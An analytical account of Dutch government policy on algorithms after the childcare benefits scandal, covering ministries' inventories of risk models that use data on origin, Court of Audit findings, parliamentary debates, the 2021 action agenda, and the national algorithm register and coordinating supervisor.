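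Most project teams carried out only the active search at ministry level, usually by emailing a form to the ministry's units. They left the legislation and the processing register to the units, mostly without saying so. Only a few teams started from the register. Others often explained that they already knew it was out of date, the weakness Ceder and Leijten had asked about in 2021.

Knops had relied on the data protection officers when D66 asked about the regulators. These officers reviewed the work at five of the ten ministries and only received information about it at three. The officer at General Affairs was not involved, and Foreign Affairs had no data protection officer at the time.

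During the operation, most ministries widened their search from risk models to all processing of data on origin. The border police, whose use of ethnicity the appeal court ruled discriminatory in 2023, limited their search to risk models.

The auditors could see that every ministry had tested whether its uses were lawful, but could not always reconstruct how it had tested for improper use. Some teams had considered proportionality and whether a less harmful alternative was available, which are part of Knops's test. Others had looked at social acceptability or "the presence of discrimination", without a method others could repeat.

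The government's chief information officer, who had commissioned the audit, replied that these differences fitted the chosen approach, because ministries were supposed to have room to adapt it to their own situation and the three tracks had been optional. Knops's letter of April 2021 did give ministries room in how they searched, although he presented the three tracks as the way the inventory would take place. For the test, however, he had asked for uniform definitions and criteria, so the reply does not explain why ministries judged improper use so differently.

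Only Interior, Defence and Justice had drawn up clean-up actions. They had also interpreted the task broadly or taken relatively many precautions. They may have found more because they searched harder, or because the police, the armed forces and the immigration service handle more data on origin than most other organisations do. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it makes a finding of "nothing improper" from a ministry with a narrow search much less reassuring.

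### The 2025 survey of selection tools

For a later study, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2025), Pro Facto asked public services how they used automated tools to select cases for checking, whether or not these tools contained data on origin. The NPD, a network of public service providers, commissioned the study, and the Interior Ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) paid for it. The ministry sent it to parliament in June 2026 with the government's response.

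The services said that an official always examines a selected case before taking any decision with legal consequences. But officials also examined every case that the childcare benefit model selected, so this check alone offers limited protection. The services also said that they do not keep or share the selections. If so, there is less risk of repeating what happened with contaminated data, where one organisation's suspicion of a person could reach other organisations. The services acknowledged that their decisions do not tell people that a tool had selected them, although some services were working on this.

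The researchers noted that services may not recognise all their tools as risk selection, because the line between ordinary selection and selection by risk profile is unclear. A service that does not recognise a tool as risk selection is unlikely to report it or test it for discrimination. The ministry reached the same conclusion from its own conversations with the services, five years after Knops asked his colleagues to start looking. The study was designed to give a first impression and its findings cannot be generalised to all public services, so it cannot show how many such tools there are.

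## Rules, supervision and the algorithm register

While the ministries searched for models they already used, MPs also wanted binding rules for new ones, a supervisor to enforce those rules and a public list that outsiders could check. MPs had asked for most of this before the committee on the benefits scandal published its report.

### The debate of December 2020

On 10 December 2020, a week before that report came out, Knops and Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, discussed digital policy with MPs (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2021). Nevin Özütok of GroenLinks suggested three steps that Amnesty International also supported: a binding human rights test before government bodies develop or use an algorithm, a specialised supervisor, and more transparency, including a ban on self-learning algorithms in government tasks.

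Kees Verhoeven of D66 asked why the "algorithm watchdog" was making no progress. Two years earlier he had tabled a motion on supervision with Harry van der Molen of the CDA, Knops's party. He recalled that MPs had once asked six supervisors which of them was responsible for algorithms, and four had said they were. Van der Molen asked which departments use algorithms, and how.

Knops described the cabinet's work on algorithms as catching up and left the details to Dekker. He said more about "smart cities", where municipalities use sensors and data to manage things like traffic and crowds. He favoured controlled experiments, with openness about what happens to the data and whether it is biased. Municipalities had told him they wanted guidance from national government on what should be allowed, and he thought the ministries had an important role in providing it.

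Dekker agreed that government should not use an algorithm it cannot explain, but he refused to ban self-learning algorithms, because some are easy to explain. He gave the example of software that distinguishes benign moles from malignant ones. This was a poor example, since such software usually relies on neural networks, whose individual classifications are hard to explain.

Knops saw no need for an algorithm watchdog "for now". The Data Protection Authority already supervised the use of personal data, other bodies supervised their own fields, and a new authority would overlap with them. He did not rule one out, and hoped for more clarity within one or two years.

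Dekker told Van der Molen that nobody had collected this information. He said every government organisation that takes decisions probably uses some kind of algorithm, so he did not believe in making an enormous list. He preferred the principle that an organisation must be able to explain a decision when the person concerned asks. But people can only ask about an algorithm if they suspect that one was involved. Parents in the benefits scandal could hardly have asked about a risk score that even the officials checking their applications never saw.

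### What the Court of Audit found and what Knops took from it

Knops set out his own position in a letter to the Tweede Kamer on 29 January 2021, answering Azarkan's motion for a legal framework (no. 35). He wrote that algorithms were already subject to data protection law, administrative law, the constitution, human rights treaties and private law. Many of these rules were "open norms", general requirements that someone has to interpret for each use. The cabinet had issued guidelines for government data analysis in 2019 rather than wait for the courts to interpret the norms, and was now considering which parts to make compulsory.

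He also relied on *Aandacht voor algoritmes* ("Attention to algorithms"), a new report from the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2021). He wrote that it showed that government mostly used simple algorithms with limited impact on citizens, and that a person was involved whenever it used a learning algorithm.

This summary is accurate but not very reassuring. The Court had asked ministries to report algorithms that predict or prescribe something and have a substantial impact. At most 10% of those reported were advanced. About half automated administrative work or applied simple laws; one of these was a decision tree that determines whether the owner of a listed house can get a subsidy. But around a quarter helped officials choose where to direct checks and other resources. The Court warned that these could discriminate, and that their advice could influence officials' decisions.

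A simple algorithm is easier to explain, but it can still do harm, for example by adding points for foreign nationality. Human involvement doesn't guarantee against harm either, since the tax authority's model would have counted as a learning algorithm with a person involved.

Knops left other findings by the Court of Audit out of his answer to Azarkan. Almost all ministries said they had no good central overview of the algorithms they used, and neither did the government's chief information officer, who worked at Knops's ministry. Ministers therefore could not limit the risks in time. The Court examined three algorithms in detail and found that measures against bias were often missing. Privacy and data specialists usually helped to develop algorithms, but lawyers and policy advisers did not. The ministries chose what to report and the Court did not aim for a complete inventory, so it could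 have missed worse cases.

Knops had already replied to a draft in December, in a letter published as the Ministerie van BZK's *Conceptrapport 'Aandacht voor algoritmes'* (2020). He listed five conclusions that he recognised, all favourable, including the attention paid to privacy and the auditors' ability to inspect the algorithms. The list did not include the lack of an overview or the conclusion that the government was not paying enough attention to citizens.

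The Court had recommended telling citizens, in one logical place, which data the important algorithms use, roughly how they work and what effects they have. It suggested a dashboard like the one for large government IT projects. The Court finalised its report on 14 January, five days before Klaver asked for a register, so the idea did not come only from MPs angry about the scandal. Knops replied that the guidelines were being improved, that a human rights assessment was coming, and that legislation already gave insight into the algorithms. The last point is weak, because the Court had found that this legislation is often hard to read or understand.

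Knops and the Court also disagreed about common standards. Knops wanted to balance uniformity against the needs of each ministry, and warned about the administrative burden. The Court answered that staff in nearly all ministries wanted more uniform terms and standards, and that agreements on algorithms should not be optional. The later search for unlawful models supported the Court's view, because ministries had no shared framework and judged improper use in very different ways.

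### The joint agenda of June 2021

On 10 June 2021 the cabinet presented a fuller plan of eight actions in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en voor Rechtsbescherming* (2021). Ollongren, Dekker and Knops signed the letter with Mona Keijzer, the State Secretary for Economic Affairs.

| Action | What the cabinet planned |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal obstacles | Create a legal basis for using sensitive data to prevent discrimination; study what now counts as personal data |
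| 2. International rules | Help shape the rules on AI of the European Union and the Council of Europe |
| 3. Legal safeguards | Propose further safeguards, such as duties to inform the public and explain algorithms, where EU rules fall short |
| 4. Guidelines | Promote and update the guidelines for data analysis; have legal and ethical experts test them |
| 5. Transparency | Study municipal registers, then run a trial |
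| 6. Practical tools | Collect tools in an online toolbox; study how public services can best apply them |
| 7. Research | Fund experiments with AI that protects human rights |
| 8. Supervision | Improve cooperation, work towards one supervisory framework and evaluate supervision in 2022 |

The letter also listed 15 rules and tools that supplemented general law and noted how binding each one was. Ten were voluntary. The status of four others, including the European Commission's proposal for an AI law and the Dutch register, was still undecided. Only the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR already required, was compulsory.

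The voluntary tools included the guidelines, a handbook on preventing discrimination when designing AI systems, and the human rights assessment for algorithms. Utrecht University was developing this assessment for the cabinet, to help organisations find and reduce risks throughout an algorithm's life. Özütok had asked for such a test to be a condition for using any algorithm.

There were good reasons to start with voluntary tools and delay a law. Most of the tools were new, and the cabinet wanted to spend a year trying them out with ministries, public services and local authorities. EU law would also override any conflicting national rules. But even without a law, ministers could have agreed to make the assessment standard practice in their own ministries.

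However, making a tool compulsory does not ensure that organisations use it properly, so someone also has to check. The tax authority ran its benefits model without an adequate DPIA for two years after the GDPR took effect.

The cabinet concluded that there were in principle no legal gaps in supervision, only some fragmentation in practice. An annex, the *Inventarisatie projectgroep normering en toezicht algoritmen*, explains that officials had found no gaps in the supervisors' existing tasks and powers over government algorithms, so they did not consider a new supervisor necessary for the time being. A working group of 20 supervisors, set up in spring 2020, would help them coordinate.

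The conclusion about legal powers may well be right, but it does not address Verhoeven's complaint. Even if the law covers every algorithm, four supervisors who all consider themselves responsible can each leave a difficult case to the others. The cabinet acknowledged that some algorithms could escape supervision and that supervisors needed more capacity. It would decide later whether the Central Government Audit Service should audit algorithms regularly.

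In its October 2021 report on the benefits scandal, Amnesty International repeated its call for binding human rights assessments. A month later, Van Huffelen gave a detailed account of the benefits model. The account was valuable, but it came more than a year after the tax authority had shut the model down. A register could provide such information while a model is still in use.

### From a register to a trial

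Klaver's motion asked the government to set up a register. In the June agenda, the cabinet promised to look at the registers of Amsterdam, Utrecht and Rotterdam and then try out "a concrete transparency instrument, such as an algorithm register". This wording allowed the cabinet to try something other than a register.

In April, two GroenLinks MPs had asked Knops for a precise timetable. The exchange between Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops (2021), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, began with Rotterdam's welfare fraud model but covered government algorithms in general. On 3 June, a week before the agenda, Knops answered that his ministry was studying whether a register was useful and necessary. He said one could contain the type of algorithm, the data used, the quality standards applied and a contact for questions. He referred the MPs to a letter due in mid-June for the timetable,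 but the June agenda set no date for the trial.

The House had already decided that it wanted a register, so studying whether one was necessary mainly caused delay. A trial to find out what to publish was sensible, however, because citizens may have little use for technical descriptions, and the Court of Audit had warned that too much openness about an algorithm could show people how to commit fraud.

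### Municipal algorithms

Bouchallikh and Bromet also wanted to know how Knops would get an overview of all government algorithms. Rotterdam did not even have a list of its own. They asked whether he would press each local authority to put one person in charge of its algorithms.

Knops replied that he had no overview of how municipalities used algorithms, and that keeping one was their responsibility. He had received no signs of similar problems elsewhere, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because he was not monitoring municipalities. In December he had said that ministries had an important role in guiding municipalities, and his ministry did offer them tools. But without information on what municipalities were doing, the ministry could not tell whether the guidance helped.

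The MPs asked how many models the supervisors had tested and how many had proved problematic. Knops named the bodies that could investigate, including municipal audit offices, the Data Protection Authority and the national ombudsman, but gave no numbers. He also told Bouchallikh and colleagues that the Court of Audit's report contained an overview of the algorithms central government used, although the Court had made clear that this inventory was incomplete.

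The next Interior Minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, took a similar position. After questions from Leijten, she declined to order a central investigation into local governments' algorithms, partly because municipalities were responsible for such investigations themselves, according to the magazine Compact.

Rotterdam's audit office had shown that local scrutiny can work, but the Data Protection Authority was less optimistic about local scrutiny in general. It wrote in its *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) that local and regional authorities use most of the public sector's AI systems, but that institutions meant to check them, such as audit offices and ombudsmen, have limited capacity and expertise.

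### The register and the coordinating supervisor

In May 2022, four months after Knops left, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that six of the nine public-sector algorithms it had tested did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The Court had picked different types of algorithm, so this is not a failure rate for government as a whole. Even so, the result shows that existing law and voluntary guidance had not been enough to ensure that public bodies met these requirements.

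The Algemene Rekenkamer wrote in its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, that organisations did not check their algorithms for errors that could disadvantage some people. It repeated two recommendations from 2021, including one to record agreements about algorithms and monitor whether everyone keeps to them.

The Netherlands Court of Audit also found that abandoning an algorithm can leave staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. The Social Insurance Bank, for example, had stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets. This finding supports Knops's argument that such tools are useful, but not his confidence in the existing safeguards.

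Van Huffelen, by then State Secretary for Digitisation, promised to address the shortcomings with the ministries. She also had a study by the Rathenau Institute that the cabinet had announced in the June agenda. According to the trade magazine Computable, the institute recommended making the legal requirements and ethical principles easier to apply and strengthening ethical expertise in government. The government later combined its separate tools in one algorithm framework, which *The Dutch legal framework for algorithms* describes. The framework gives guidance for every stage of an algorithm's life.

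The national algorithm register opened in December 2022, almost two years after Klaver's motion, and publication was voluntary. In January 2023 the Data Protection Authority became the coordinating supervisor for algorithms. It looks for risks that cut across sectors and brings the other supervisors together, but they keep their own fields and it cannot take over their cases. This is a compromise between Verhoeven's proposal for a watchdog and Dekker's objection to it.

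The register remained far from complete. In 2024 the Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about AI, and they reported 433 systems that they used or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Only about 5% of these were in the register. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because some systems were harmless, such as software that takes notes in meetings. But DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 82 of the systems in use had a role in regulation and compliance, and citizens have more reason to want to know about those.

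The EU's AI Act, which grew out of the proposal that the cabinet was waiting for in 2021, requires public bodies to register their use of most high-risk AI systems in an EU database. But most Dutch government systems count as "minimal risk", according to DutchNews.nl. A risk model that consists only of rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, in which case the registration duty does not apply.
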